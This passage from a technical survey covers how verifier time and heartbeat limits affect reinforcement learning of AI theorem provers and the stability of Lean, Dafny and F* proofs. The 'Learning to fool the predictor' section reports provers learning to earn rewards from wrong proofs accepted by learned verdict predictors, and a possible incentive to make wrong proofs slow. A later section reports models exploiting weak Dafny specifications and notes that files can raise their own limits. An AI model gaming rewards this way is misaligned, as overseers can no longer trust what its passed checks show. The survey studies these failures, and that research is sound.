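Every model had 180 seconds per proof in this final test, whatever limit it had trained with, so a tighter time limit in the test can't explain the 13-second model's lower score. That model trailed the 60-second model by 2.6 percentage points (about 13 problems) on single attempts and by 1.6 points (about eight problems) with 32 attempts.

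Milikic and colleagues repeated the pass@1 test five times for each model. The standard deviation was 0.6 points for both Lean-only models, so the 2.6-point gap between them is much larger than the variation from testing. The pass@32 gap is less certain, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 1.1 points over three repeats. Repeated tests don't show how much the scores would change if the models were trained again. Only the hybrid was retrained, with a different random seed, and the second run scored 62.7% at pass@1 and 72.1% at pass@32, both within half a point of the first. If the Lean-only runs vary by a similar amount, the pass@1 gap is real. Two runs of a different setup are weak evidence that they do, but Kim and Yun provide even less.

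After training, both Lean-only models were more reliable on a single attempt but proved fewer problems in 32 attempts (the pass@32 column) than the model they started from. Milikic and colleagues attribute this to sharpening, in which training concentrates the model on approaches that already work and makes rarer ones even rarer. The loss was 1.5 points at 60 seconds and 3.1 points, or about 15 problems, at 13 seconds. The stricter timeout could well have caused the larger loss, if the only proofs the model could find for some hard theorems took longer than 13 seconds to check. Milikic and colleagues don't report which problems the model lost or how long the missing proofs took, so this explanation remains a guess.

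Even with the 60-second limit, some valid proofs earned no reward. In a sample of 24,576 attempts, 3.5% timed out, or about 36 per step, and many of those proofs were valid. Milikic and colleagues don't report how many timed out under the 13-second limit, but the number must have been higher.

A shorter timeout doesn't always speed up training. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write programs together with proofs that the programs are correct. They allowed 30 seconds per check for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and 90 for Nagini, a verifier for Python. A timeout counted as a failure to verify, as in the Lean experiments, but lowering the limit did not shorten training steps. In a system like that, a stricter limit would withhold rewards without saving time.

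### Replacing slow checks with predictions

The hybrid works as follows:

1. The prover writes its 1,024 proofs, and the system then unloads it from the eight GPUs to make room for other models.
2. The 64 Lean processes start checking the proofs, with a limit of 60 seconds each.
3. Meanwhile, each GPU loads a classifier, which reads its share of 128 proofs and estimates the probability that Lean would accept each one. Any proof below 0.5 counts as invalid.
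4. The GPUs then load a second model for the proofs that remain. It copies out each proof and inserts the goals and error messages that it expects from Lean. If it predicts an error, the proof counts as invalid.
5. When the last GPU finishes, after 90 seconds on average, the system cancels every Lean check still running. Proofs that Lean has finished keep Lean's verdict, and the rest get the predicted one.

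By that point Lean has finished about 43% of the proofs. A proof that fails a simple automatic screen, for instance because it contains `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, still fails whatever the prediction. The system doesn't correct wrong predictions later.

The hybrid did better than the 13-second limit because a slow proof still had a chance of a reward. It also needed Lean's verdicts. When Milikic and colleagues trained on predictions alone, pass@1 fell to 59.0%, about the same as with the 13-second limit. The Lean verdicts added almost no time, since the checks run on CPUs while the GPUs are busy.

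Training the predictors, however, took about 740 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and required 4.84 million Lean programs labelled with Lean's verdicts. A full training run of the prover takes roughly 400 GPU-hours with Lean alone and 270 with the hybrid, so a group that had to train its own predictors would need about six runs to save as many GPU-hours as that training used. The hybrid may also save less for groups with more processors. Milikic and colleagues mention other projects that used 640 cores or thousands, although on their own cluster going from 64 Lean processes to 96 increased throughput by less than 1%. They think the slowest checks were limiting throughput.

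### Learning to fool the predictor

Unlike a timeout, the hybrid can reward a wrong proof, and a model in training can learn which wrong proofs are accepted. To track this, Milikic and colleagues ran Lean afterwards on all the proofs from selected training steps and calculated the false-positive rate, the share of invalid proofs that the predictor accepted. They also trained provers with two weaker predictors: the classifier from step 3 on its own (with a stricter threshold of 0.86) and a much smaller classifier called ModernBERT.

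| Predictor in the hybrid | False positives, step 25 | Step 125 | Step 250 | Prover's pass@1 | Prover's pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 17.8% | 25.7% | 28.9% | 62.2% | 72.4% |
| Classifier alone | 37.0% | 56.9% | 74.1% | 57.6% | 70.3% |
| ModernBERT | 87.6% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 48.4% | 63.1% |

The prover's scores come from about step 170, so the last set of false-positive rates describes training beyond that point.

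With ModernBERT, the prover ended up worse than before training, when its pass@1 was 53.8%. By step 125, ModernBERT was accepting almost every wrong proof, so proofs that Lean hadn't finished checking were almost always rewarded. The classifier alone gave better results, but the prover still did worse than the one trained with the 13-second limit, which had a pass@1 of 59.8%. Rewarding so many wrong proofs did more damage than withholding rewards from slow valid ones.

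The two-stage predictor degraded much less, and its 28.9% figure overstates the harm because Lean's result replaces the prediction whenever the check finishes in time. If the errors were spread evenly between finished and unfinished checks, about 16% of wrong proofs would have earned a reward at step 250. The actual share could be higher or lower, since proofs with unfinished checks tend to be slower and may be harder to judge.

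The hybrid also gives the prover a new incentive to make wrong proofs slow. A wrong proof that Lean rejects within 90 seconds gets no reward, but one that is still running at the cutoff goes to the predictor, which might accept it. With the two-stage predictor, there is no sign that the prover learned to do this. Lean finished checking 42.8% of proofs in time at step 25 and 43.7% at step 250, and this share should have fallen if the prover had been learning to stall. With ModernBERT, the share fell from 36.7% to 28.5% at step 125, then recovered to 33.4%. Stalling might explain the drop, but each run cancels its Lean checks when its own predictor finishes, so a change in the predictor's speed would also affect the share.

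### Why the two results differ

Kim and Yun's model did at least as well with a 15-second timeout as with a 30-second one, while Milikic and colleagues' model did clearly worse with 13 seconds than with 60. The most likely reason is that the second model's valid proofs took longer to check. In an invented example, checking times are lognormal with a standard deviation of 1 in the logarithm. If the median valid proof takes 3 seconds, a 15-second limit lets through 95% of valid proofs, and a 30-second limit adds only 4 points. If the median is 10 seconds, a 13-second limit lets through 60% and a 60-second limit 96%, so with the shorter limit the model loses more than a third of the rewards it would get with the longer one.

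The two setups differ in ways that would produce such a gap. Kim and Yun's model could write at most 1,024 tokens, all Lean code. The prover in the other experiment could write up to 30,720, which left room to reason first and then write a much longer proof. Lean doesn't check the reasoning, but a model that can plan may attempt more elaborate proofs.

The amount of work Lean did per second may also have differed between the two experiments. Milikic and colleagues ran 64 Lean processes on one machine, with 16 proofs per process at every step. If Kim and Yun's machine was less busy, their 15 seconds would have allowed more heartbeats than the other group's 13. The two groups also used different versions of Lean, 4.9.0-rc1 and 4.15.0.

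The experiments also differed in their starting models and training. Kim and Yun used LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights, and their model improved by at most a couple of points on miniF2F. The other prover improved by more than eight points on single attempts with the 60-second limit. When training changes a model as little as it changed Kim and Yun's, lost rewards can't make much difference, and small random effects can decide which timeout gives the better result.

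The experiment by Milikic and colleagues gives better evidence than Kim and Yun's of how much a strict training timeout hurts performance. Milikic and colleagues tested every model under the same generous limit, measured the noise in their tests, and found a larger gap. However, they compared only two limits with one prover. Kim and Yun's 5-second result also suggests that a strict timeout hurts performance, but their preference for 15 seconds over 30 would need repeated runs before anyone should adopt it.

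Neither study reports how many heartbeats the accepted proofs used or how often they would pass if rerun, which are the most important measurements for studying near-limit proofs. A model trained with a 13-second timeout might write proofs that check quickly or proofs that take 12.5 seconds, and its miniF2F score under a 180-second limit would not show which. Recording the checking time of every accepted proof in the 13- and 60-second runs would have distinguished the two.

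### Rewards that count checking time

Unlike a simple cutoff, a reward that charges for time gives a model a reason to leave headroom. Cosler, Cremers and colleagues (2026), in *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs*, built one for Tamarin, a tool that checks the security of communication protocols. Their system builds a proof step by step, and the reward for a step is

$$R = -(1 + \beta b + \alpha t + \tau h)$$

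Every step carries a penalty of 1, so shorter proofs score better. The term b is an added penalty for steps that leave more options to search through. The term t is the time Tamarin took, as a fraction of a maximum, and h is a fixed penalty for a step that runs past its timeout but succeeds on a longer second try. The Greek letters are the weights on these added penalties. With a time weight of 0.3, the highest they used, a step that takes half the maximum time carries a penalty of 1.15 instead of 1.

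This treats a timeout very differently from the Lean experiments. A slow step that eventually works gets a larger penalty than a fast one, but the system can still use it. Only a step that also fails the longer try is ruled out. The trained system found shorter proofs than Tamarin's standard search in most of the case studies. But Cosler and colleagues didn't test the time penalties separately, and the basic penalty of 1 per step already favours short proofs, so it is unclear how much the time penalties contributed.

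If shorter proofs tend to be faster, as Kim and Yun's explanation assumes, rewarding short proofs might be a simpler way to get fast ones. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) describes a Lean prover whose developers tried adding a score for proof quality, including the number of tactics, to the reward. They saw no obvious improvement.

In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a model solely to shorten existing Lean proofs. Its reward is the fraction of the proof that it removes, so cutting 1,000 tokens to 400 earns 0.6, and an invalid or longer proof earns 0. At test time, they generate many candidates, keep the shortest valid one and start again from there. This reduced the length of miniF2F proofs by 87% on average. But only 28% of the shortened proofs became at least 1.5 times faster to check, and some became slower. A one-line call to a powerful tactic can take longer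 to check than the twenty simple steps it replaces.

Gu and colleagues then used the same procedure but kept the candidate with the fewest heartbeats instead of the fewest tokens. The short but slow proofs disappeared, and 138 of the 194 miniF2F proofs became more than 10% faster. A 10% speedup can be enough for a proof that needs only a little more headroom, since it would bring one that uses 198,000 of its 200,000 heartbeats down to about 180,000.

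## What happens when proofs are checked again

The best audit so far covers proofs that Lean had failed to finish checking. Of the 24,576 rollouts from their prover, Milikic and colleagues rechecked the 870 (3.5%) that had timed out at 60 seconds, this time allowing 600 seconds each. Lean accepted 463 and rejected 334. The other 73 timed out again.

Of the proofs that got a verdict, 58% were valid. The share was 64% among the rollouts that Lean had finished within 60 seconds, so a timeout was only slight evidence of a mistake. Even if all 73 unfinished proofs were wrong, more than half of the 870 were correct. Because of the limit, about 19 valid proofs in every 1,024 (the size of one training step) received no reward, or 3% of all the valid proofs in the sample.

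Some of the 334 rejected proofs may have been correct too. If the verifier's limit of 800,000 heartbeats still applied during the recheck, a slow but valid proof could have run out of heartbeats long before the 600 seconds were up.

The audit counts valid proofs that took from just over 60 seconds to 600. It does not directly measure how many accepted proofs fell just inside the limit, such as one that took 59 seconds and might fail next time. About 97% of the valid proofs finished within 60 seconds, which allows a rough estimate. If run times are lognormal with a standard deviation between 0.5 and 1.5 in the logarithm, then 80 to 270 of the roughly 15,000 accepted proofs took more than 54 seconds. With the 8% timing noise assumed earlier, about a quarter of those, or 20 to 70 proofs, would fail a rerun. Chance alone would produce this many, which is less than half a percent of the accepted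 proofs.

### Why a second check can take longer

Two checks of the same proof can differ in whether Lean already has Mathlib in memory. In *AXLE*, Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026) describe a service that the company Axiom Math built to check Lean code for AI provers. They ran 5,000 machine-written competition proofs through three setups on an eight-processor machine, with a 150-second limit. AXLE and an older system, Kimina Lean Server, keep Mathlib loaded between proofs, while the third setup started Lean from scratch each time.

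| Setup | Checks at once | Median time | 90% finished within |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXLE | 8 | 1.05 s | 5.96 s |
| Kimina Lean Server | 8 | 0.75 s | 6.38 s |
| New Lean process for each proof | 8 | 5.14 s | 9.81 s |
| AXLE, overloaded | 16 | 4.68 s | 11.4 s |

Starting from scratch added about four seconds to a typical check. That hardly matters under a 60-second limit, but a 5-second limit would have stopped more than half of these checks. If Kim and Yun's pipeline loaded Mathlib for every proof, loading time could explain much of their poor result at 5 seconds.

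The last row of the table comes from a test in which Xin and colleagues ran twice as many checks as the machine had processors. The machine finished 2.09 proofs per second with or without the extra load, but the median check took about 4.5 times as long. The slowdown was smaller for slow proofs, with the 90th-percentile time only about doubling. That figure is more relevant here because proofs near a limit are usually slow. A doubling is still enough to make a proof with headroom of 1.5 fail.

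A milder slowdown can occur even when the machine isn't overloaded. In *Kimina Lean Server*, Project Numina and the Kimi Team (2025) checked 1,000 proofs on a 60-core machine, using between 8 and 60 processors. The checking rate rose from 0.83 proofs per second with 8 processors to 4.33 with 60, a 5.2-fold increase from 7.5 times as many processors. If every processor was busy throughout, the average proof took 44% longer with 60 processors than with 8. Some processors were probably idle while the last few proofs finished, in which case the true slowdown was smaller.

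The effect of processor speed is harder to isolate because neither team ran the same proofs on two kinds of processor with everything else equal. Xin and colleagues also ran Kimina Lean Server on eight processors, with similar competition proofs, and checked 2.13 proofs per second, compared with 0.83. The Lean versions and samples also differed, so only part of that 2.6-fold gap is due to the processors.

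There is even less data on memory. When a machine runs short of it, the operating system either moves data to disk, which slows every proof, or kills a process, which a poorly designed grader may record as a failed proof. Neither team measured how often memory shortages change a verdict.

None of the slowdowns that Xin and colleagues measured changed a verdict. All three systems accepted the same 4,708 proofs, rejected the same 287 and timed out on the same 5, and the totals were identical at every load tested. The verdicts held because the 150-second limit was generous. Even on the overloaded machine, 90% of checks finished in under 12.5 seconds. Under a 4-second limit, more than half of the checks would have finished with eight running at once, but fewer than half with sixteen.

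A second check can also take longer because it does more work. Comparator, a strict checker from the organisation that develops Lean, replays every declaration through the kernel instead of relying on the first pass. On 1,000 real requests to AXLE, the median time was 0.97 seconds for AXLE's check and 95.7 seconds for Comparator, which reached its 600-second limit on 62 of them. At most one of those timeouts was on a proof that AXLE had accepted, because AXLE accepted at most 59 of the 1,000 requests and Comparator accepted 58 of those.

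Checks can also fail because of infrastructure problems unrelated to Lean. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a large machine-assisted Lean project that ran automatic audits on every proposed change. Between May and July 2026, 49 of 4,113 runs failed. In 42 of them, the cause was a transient timeout on the machine running the job, an error in fetching the files, or an empty job step. In the other seven, the audits had found a real problem. A 1% rate of spurious failures is manageable when someone investigates each one, but an automatic grader that gives every failure a reward of 0 would lose more valid proofs this way than the near-limit estimate above suggests.

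### What changes a heartbeat count

People who work with both heartbeats and seconds trust heartbeats more. Buzzard (2026), in *trace.profiler.useHeartbeats RFC*, calls heartbeat output "far more stable" than seconds, which differ each time Lean restarts. In the same thread, Ullrich mentions an unfinished, Linux-only change that would let Lean count processor instructions, which are similarly deterministic and closer to real time.

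A proof's heartbeat count barely changes on another machine if the Lean build stays the same. Cheng (2026), in *Compile-Gated Lean Proof Refactoring with Enterprise Agent Practices*, describes an entry to the Lean Refactor Arena, a competition to make existing proofs shorter and cheaper to check. Cheng had two entries and measured the heartbeats of the competition's 60 original proofs for each, using different machines. The two readings for a proof never differed by more than 0.09%. A difference of that size is about 180 heartbeats for a proof that needs 198,000, so the proof would still fit under a limit of 200,000. Repeated readings on one machine vary even less, and Cheng's system treats a saving of three heartbeats as real.

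An unrelated change to Lean can also change the heartbeat count slightly. Reichert (2025) reports a case in *mathlib test build fails (8 instead of 7 heartbeats)*. After Reichert added two constructs to Lean that nothing used yet, a Mathlib test failed because a one-word proof of a = a needed 8 heartbeats instead of 7. The test passed again without the new constructs. Someone had recently changed the expected number from 8 to 7 for the same kind of reason, and nobody in the thread could explain the extra heartbeat.

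One heartbeat is 1,000 allocations, so if Lean rounds down, the count could rise from 7 to 8 with anywhere from one extra allocation to just under 2,000. Ullrich said that messages with exact counts "regularly break" when Mathlib runs against Lean's nightly development builds, and the developers changed the tests to round down to the nearest 1,000. An increase this small could only make a proof fail if it was already within a heartbeat or two of its limit.

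Changing a file's imports can have a far larger effect. In *Heartbeats and imports*, Nelson (2024) had Lean find the same algebraic structure with three sets of imports. The search took 8,674 heartbeats with one Mathlib file, 30,345 with a second file added, and 2,538 with all of Mathlib. Nelson had raised the limit on instance search from the default of 20,000 to 200,000. Under the default, the search would succeed with one file, fail with two, and succeed with all of Mathlib.

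Alex Best explained that adding imports can lower a proof's heartbeat count as well as raise it, because each import gives the search more facts to try, and some lead nowhere while others are shortcuts. A grader that replaces a proof's imports can therefore change the count without any change to the proof itself. Xin and colleagues replaced the imports in their timing test, giving every file the single line `import Mathlib` so that all the systems had the same input. In their sample, 94.16% of the proofs passed, about the same as the 94.1% that the dataset's publisher reports.

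One large project worked hard to prevent this kind of change. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a proof written by teams of agents running its AI model, Claude. In an assessment that Anthropic quotes, Claude says that 31% of the proof's bytes are generated preambles, which switch off instances and `simp` lemmas to keep each proof's environment fixed.

Most verdicts stay the same after an update to Lean or Mathlib, even though an update can change some heartbeat counts a great deal. Milikic and colleagues checked 23,092 machine-written candidates under Lean 4.9.0-rc1 and again under 4.15.0, and 98.9% got the same verdict. Of the 259 that changed, 247 went from valid to invalid. They don't say how many of those ran out of heartbeats and how many broke because a lemma had a new name or form, which no amount of headroom would have prevented.

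### When the reading is wrong

Mathlib's `#count_heartbeats` command reports how many heartbeats a declaration used. In *Is count_heartbeats broken* (April 2025), Kudryashov noticed that replacing an automated tactic with an explicit proof left the reported number unchanged. Kudryashov suspected the cause was that Lean had begun to elaborate theorems in separate threads. Buzzard tried three small examples and found nothing obviously wrong.

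Michael Stoll found a clear case that September in a lemma from number theory. Lean's profiler measured 3.5 seconds in one tactic and 4.3 seconds of type checking, but the command reported only 336 heartbeats. Lean also warned that several tactics in the proof never ran. When Stoll turned off threaded elaboration with `Elab.async false`, the warnings disappeared and the count rose to 126,266.

The default limit of 200,000 is almost 600 times the first reading and about 1.6 times the second. Kim Morrison then changed the command so that it turns off threading automatically. Anyone relying on counts from the months before that fix should measure them again with threading off. Cheng's measurements were made with threading off.

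A misplaced option can cause similar trouble. Cheng warns that when several `set_option … in` lines precede a theorem, they can attach to the command that measures it instead of to the theorem. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below $10^{14}$* (2026) lists a related fault, in which a documentation comment separated an option from its theorem. In the same project, a large table comparison stopped at the default heartbeat limit before finishing, but a script filtered the log so that the records showed a pass. The developers later found and fixed these faults.

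### Reruns of proofs that had passed

Several groups have rechecked accepted machine-written proofs, some on other hardware. None reports an accepted proof that later timed out close to a limit. They also don't report how far below the limits the proofs ran, so it is hard to tell whether near-limit proofs passed again or whether there were hardly any.

Li and Li (2026) report the largest rerun under unchanged conditions in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, a study of how two models respond to Lean's error messages. They resubmitted all 7,217 accepted proofs in their released data to the same version of Lean, and every one passed again. An earlier recheck had overturned 224 of 3,197 verdicts because the original screen had missed `sorry` or an equivalent placeholder in those proofs.

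If these proofs had been as close to their time limit as those in Milikic and colleagues' sample are estimated to be, 10 to 35 of them should have failed. None did, which suggests that they had more time to spare. The machines may also have been less busy the second time, which would have allowed some proofs near the limit to pass.

Milikic and colleagues made a smaller comparison of the same kind. They reran Lean on a sample of 2,004 programs, and the results disagreed with four of the stored labels. However, they excluded runs that returned no verdict, so a proof that had passed before but now timed out would not have counted as a disagreement.

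Cheng entered 60 machine-written proofs in a competition, where the organisers checked and scored them on their own server. Cheng had predicted an average of 86.309 points, and the actual average was 86.31. A rejected proof scores zero and would typically have lowered the average by about 1.4 points, so all 60 must have passed. But these proofs are unlikely to be near a limit, because the competition rewards saving heartbeats and Cheng's system had cut heartbeat use by 82% on average.

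The organisers also rerun the leading entries' code to produce proofs again, which is a different test from rechecking existing proofs. Cheng warns that a rerun will produce different proofs, partly because the system has time limits of its own. In one trial, Cheng ran the same rewriting step twice on the same input, without an AI model. Both runs changed the same 52 proofs, but eight came out differently because the step's plan depends on measured compile times.

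Rechecks of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which AI helped to produce in November 2026, used the most varied hardware. Molnár (2026), in *From Proof Construction to Independent Checking*, lists four people who successfully checked a compact version of about 113,000 lines, using an AMD workstation, a shared university server and two ARM machines. Molnár's own run took 3 hours and 47 minutes on eight processor cores and included seven passes by various proof checkers. It was limited to 72 GiB of memory and could not use disk space as extra memory, so running out would have stopped it instead of slowing it down.

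The log of Molnár's successful run is called `comparator-retry.log`, which suggests an earlier attempt, but Molnár doesn't mention one. Failed attempts are worth reporting, even when the cause is trivial. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a separate record for every retry, so that anyone can see how many attempts a pass took.

Anthropic's recheck of the Fermat proof involved the most theorems. The agents had proved each theorem separately on a shared platform. Anthropic's team then recompiled all 29,511 outside the platform and built them as a single project, which takes almost six hours on 96 cores. They also ran Comparator and nanoda, an independent version of Lean's kernel, and both accepted the result. Anthropic mentions no timeouts, but thousands of the files set their own heartbeat limits, some unlimited, so the default limit would have been unlikely to stop anything.

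Upgrading the project was much harder than rechecking it. According to Claude's assessment, moving from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, changed 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files, and 5,672 needed individual repair. The assessment doesn't include a count of those that had run out of heartbeats.

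## Resource limits and unstable proofs in Dafny, F* and Isabelle

The people who rechecked Lean proofs didn't change the text of the proofs, but researchers working on other verifiers have deliberately made small changes to many proofs to see which ones stop passing. Most of this work concerns Dafny and F*, two languages in which a programmer writes code together with a precise statement of what it should do. The verifier turns each property into a logical formula, called a query, and sends it to Z3, an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver that searches for a proof automatically. The query encodes the claim that the property fails in some case, so if Z3 finds the query contradictory, the property holds. Z3 makes many arbitrary choices during the search, some based on a random seed. The verifier stops Z3 after a set number of seconds or resource units, which are Z3's own measure of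 work and roughly equivalent to Lean's heartbeats. Checking the proof again normally repeats the whole search.

### What harmless changes do

In *Mariposa*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023) took 17,043 queries from six finished verification projects and altered each one in three ways that preserve its meaning: shuffling the order of its assertions, renaming its symbols, or giving Z3 a new random seed. Each method produced 60 variants, and Z3 had 60 seconds for each.

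They call a query stable if Z3 proves at least 95% of its variants, unsolvable if it proves fewer than 5%, and unstable in between. A statistical test has to support the label with 95% confidence. A query also counts as unstable if the methods disagree, for example if it survives reseeding but not shuffling. These are the results for Z3 4.12.1, the newest version at the time:

| Project | Language or tool | Queries | Unstable | Share |
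|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo, a security hypervisor | Dafny | 2,054 | 103 | 5.0% |
| Komodo, partial rewrite in a simpler logic | Serval | 773 | 4 | 0.5% |
| VeriBetrKV, a key-value store | Dafny | 5,325 | 155 | 2.9% |
| VeriBetrKV, version with linear types | Dafny | 5,600 | 175 | 3.1% |
| DICE*, a secure boot protocol | F* | 1,536 | 12 | 0.8% |
| vWasm, a sandboxing compiler | F* | 1,755 | 4 | 0.2% |
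| All six | | 17,043 | 453 | 2.7% |

Only 60 of the 453 unstable queries were also unstable under the Z3 version that their project originally used, so most became unstable because of solver upgrades. Between Z3 4.8.5 and 4.8.8, 285 queries went from stable to unstable. Zhou and colleagues traced 192 of them to two small code changes that affected how Z3 orders the parts of an "or". The Z3 developers had independently found the same changes and have since fixed the problem.

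vWasm's developers achieved its low rate by turning off Z3's solver for non-linear arithmetic, limiting how far Z3 could unfold recursive functions, and keeping general "for all" statements to a minimum. The rates for all six projects are probably lower than what developers see day to day, because the projects were finished and someone had already fixed their worst proofs.

### Most unstable queries are not just over the limit

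Under a 60-second limit, a query that needs about 60 seconds would pass on some variants and fail on others even if Z3 behaved almost identically on all of them. To avoid counting such cases, Zhou and colleagues didn't label a query unstable if its successful variants took 48 seconds or more on average (a headroom of 1.25 or less).

This filter works only when run times vary little, because the average leaves out every variant that timed out. Suppose run times are lognormal with a median of 60 seconds. With a standard deviation of 0.08 in the logarithm, the successful variants average about 56 seconds and the filter catches the query. With a standard deviation of 0.5, they average about 42 seconds, so the query still counts as unstable.

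Giving Z3 more time is a better test of whether short limits cause instability. Zhou and colleagues raised the limit in steps to 150 seconds for Komodo and VeriBetrKV. Fewer queries were unsolvable at the longer limits, but the share that were unstable stayed about the same after some early fluctuation. In VeriBetrKV, once the limit was above 30 seconds, adding another 60 seconds barely changed which queries were unstable.

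Zhou, Shah and colleagues later studied how unstable queries fail in *Cazamariposas*. Among the failed variants of the Dafny and F* queries, about 19% failed within 10 seconds and about 78% ran until the 60-second limit, with very few in between. In the quick failures, Z3 returns "unknown" and stops, apparently because it never tried a fact that it needed, so a longer limit can't help. In the timeouts, Z3 had typically applied general rules to specific cases about 270,000 times, compared with about 4,600 in the quick failures. This suggests that it was working through irrelevant facts rather than a few seconds from finishing.

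A single passing run can therefore be very misleading about headroom. The documentation of Darum, a tool for finding fragile Dafny proofs, gives an extreme example. One definition passed once in 100 attempts, using 89 million resource units. The developer then made 300 attempts with a limit of 3 million, and one passed at about 1 million. That run had a headroom of 3, but an attempt with a new seed would almost certainly fail.

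Harder queries also tend to vary more, even relative to their longer run times. Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) found this in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* by shuffling queries from model checking, symbolic execution and a solver competition, with a limit of 20 minutes. Z3 finished about 95% of the variants in one group, so the queries looked fairly stable, but their run times still varied by an average of 22% around the mean. If those times were lognormal, a query would need a headroom of about 1.66 to pass 99% of the time, compared with 1.2 under the 8% timing noise assumed earlier. Real run times often have longer tails, so 1.66 may be too low.

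The Mariposa data also allow a rough check for selection. If developers had kept rewording their code until Z3 happened to find a quick proof, the original queries should be faster than their variants. They mostly weren't. Original queries in Komodo generally took within 50% of the median variant's time, and in vWasm the two times were nearly identical. This is weak evidence against selection, because the comparison used Z3 4.12.1, which is newer than the version Komodo's developers used, and a query that was fast by chance under an old solver might not stay fast after an upgrade.

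### Causes and repairs

In *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2024) attribute 78% of the instability to irrelevant facts given to the solver. Their tool, Shake, removes facts that seem unrelated to the goal, which reduced instability by 29% with Z3 and by 41% with another solver, cvc5.

One group tried to reduce instability by rewriting every query into a standard form, so that harmless changes would disappear before the solver saw them. According to the Cazamariposas paper, this reduced instability by 20% on one project but increased it by 76% on another, for an overall increase of 4%.

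Cazamariposas repairs one query at a time. It compares a variant that passes with one that fails, and looks for general rules that Z3 applied far too often or not often enough in the failure. It then either deletes the suspect rule or adds the specific cases that the successful proof used, and tests the edited query on 180 new variants. This stabilised 431 of 615 unstable queries, 375 of them with a single edit. In one case the cause was a function imported from an unrelated package, which a developer would have had little reason to suspect.

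In *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues suspect that much of the instability comes from ordinary, fixable solver engineering rather than a theoretical limit. The two small Z3 changes that destabilised 192 queries are consistent with that view. In *Instability Track for SMT-COMP*, Shah, Zhou and colleagues propose that the annual solver competition score stability, which would give solver developers a reason to improve it.

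Proofs in newer tools may already be more stable. In ten projects written in Verus, a verifier for Rust code, Zhou and colleagues found that 70 of 7,584 queries, or about 1%, were unstable under a 10-second limit.

### Measuring headroom in Dafny and F*

According to Dafny's documentation, the resource count is deterministic for the same build of Z3 on the same platform. The editor shows the count for each definition, and Dafny's developers generally aim to keep it below about 200,000 units. The count has some of the same weaknesses as heartbeats. Zhou and colleagues used seconds in Mariposa partly because Z3's count can leave out work done in its specialised solvers and isn't comparable across versions.

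Z3 also tends to overshoot its resource limit by 7,000 to 8,000 units, according to Dafny's reference manual, so it may stop at 27,000 when a method's limit is 20,000. The overshoot hardly matters at a limit of 200,000, but it makes very small limits imprecise.

A developer can run `dafny measure-complexity` to see how much a proof's resource use varies when the verification is repeated with different seeds, names and orderings. A companion tool can then fail the build if any proof uses too many resource units or if its usage varies by more than a chosen percentage. The documentation recommends 20% for this threshold.

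Dafny's *What is brittleness?* (2023) gives the example of a function that adds two rational numbers. One version used 303,000 resource units and failed in two of five randomised runs. Every run finished within the 10-second limit, so neither failure was a timeout. The developers then moved the steps of the argument into separate lemmas, and the function used 243,000 units and passed all five runs. Resource use had fallen by only a fifth and was still above their own target, so the simpler search probably helped more than the extra headroom. Five runs are too few to be sure the proof improved, because one that fails 45% of the time would still pass five in a row about one time in twenty. This is why Mariposa uses 60 variants.

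In F*, the option `--z3rlimit` sets the resource limit, and `--quake` repeats each query with different seeds and counts the failures. Changing only the seed misses many unstable queries. In the Mariposa study, 36.9% of the unstable Komodo queries showed up only under shuffling and 3.9% only under reseeding. Dafny's repeated runs now include shuffling and renaming for this reason.

F* also has a `--proof_recovery` option that retries failed queries. Whether retrying is a good idea depends on why the query failed. LLVM's static analyzer uses Z3 to filter bug reports, and in *Retry Z3 crosscheck queries on timeout*, one of its developers reported that retrying after a timeout made results 80–90% more stable from run to run. The rare slow runs there seemed to come from interruptions to the virtual machine, which a second try usually avoids. But if the query itself is near the limit or depends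 on a lucky seed, retries mostly help fragile proofs get accepted.

### Isabelle replays what its solvers find

Isabelle can use outside solvers to find a proof without depending on them afterwards. Its Sledgehammer tool sends the current goal and a selection of library facts to several automatic provers. If one succeeds, Sledgehammer tries to prove the goal again with Isabelle's own tactics, using only the facts that prover used. This replay has a separate time limit, one second by default, and Sledgehammer prints the replay time next to the suggested line. A line that replays in 12 milliseconds uses about 1/80 of that limit.

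The user pastes in the replayed line, so later checks usually don't repeat the external search. The exception is the `smt` tactic, which calls a solver again at each check and rebuilds the solver's proof inside Isabelle. According to Isabelle's change log, the developers restricted Z3 by default to a fragment of its features "where proof reconstruction should not fail", to make it work better with Sledgehammer.

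### Files that raise their own limits

Dafny and F* both let a file change its own limits, as Lean does. In Dafny, `{:resource_limit N}` and `{:timeLimit N}` set limits for a single function or method. `{:timeLimitMultiplier X}` is particularly risky for a grader because it multiplies the command-line time limit. With a multiplier of 10, a method can run for 100 seconds under a 10-second limit unless a separate timer stops the whole process. In F*, `#set-options` overrides the command line. According to F*'s *Pragmas*, it is most often used to change Z3's resource limits or how far Z3 unfolds definitions.

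A model trained on verifier rewards has an obvious reason to use these settings, but there seems to be no published count of how often models do so in Dafny, F* or Isabelle, and benchmarks in these languages that explicitly forbid it are hard to find. The best-documented cheating in Dafny exploits specifications too weak to require a real solution. The models trained in Tan's *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) learned to do this, which partly explains why their verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. This is a more serious problem for a grader than a raised limit, since a proof that passes with extra time still proves what it states.

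### What carries over to Lean

Random seeds matter much less in Lean, because most of its tactics behave the same way on every run. One exception is `bv_decide`, which sends problems about fixed-width binary numbers to an external solver with a time limit in seconds. The 2.7% from Mariposa is therefore not an estimate of how many Lean proofs are fragile.

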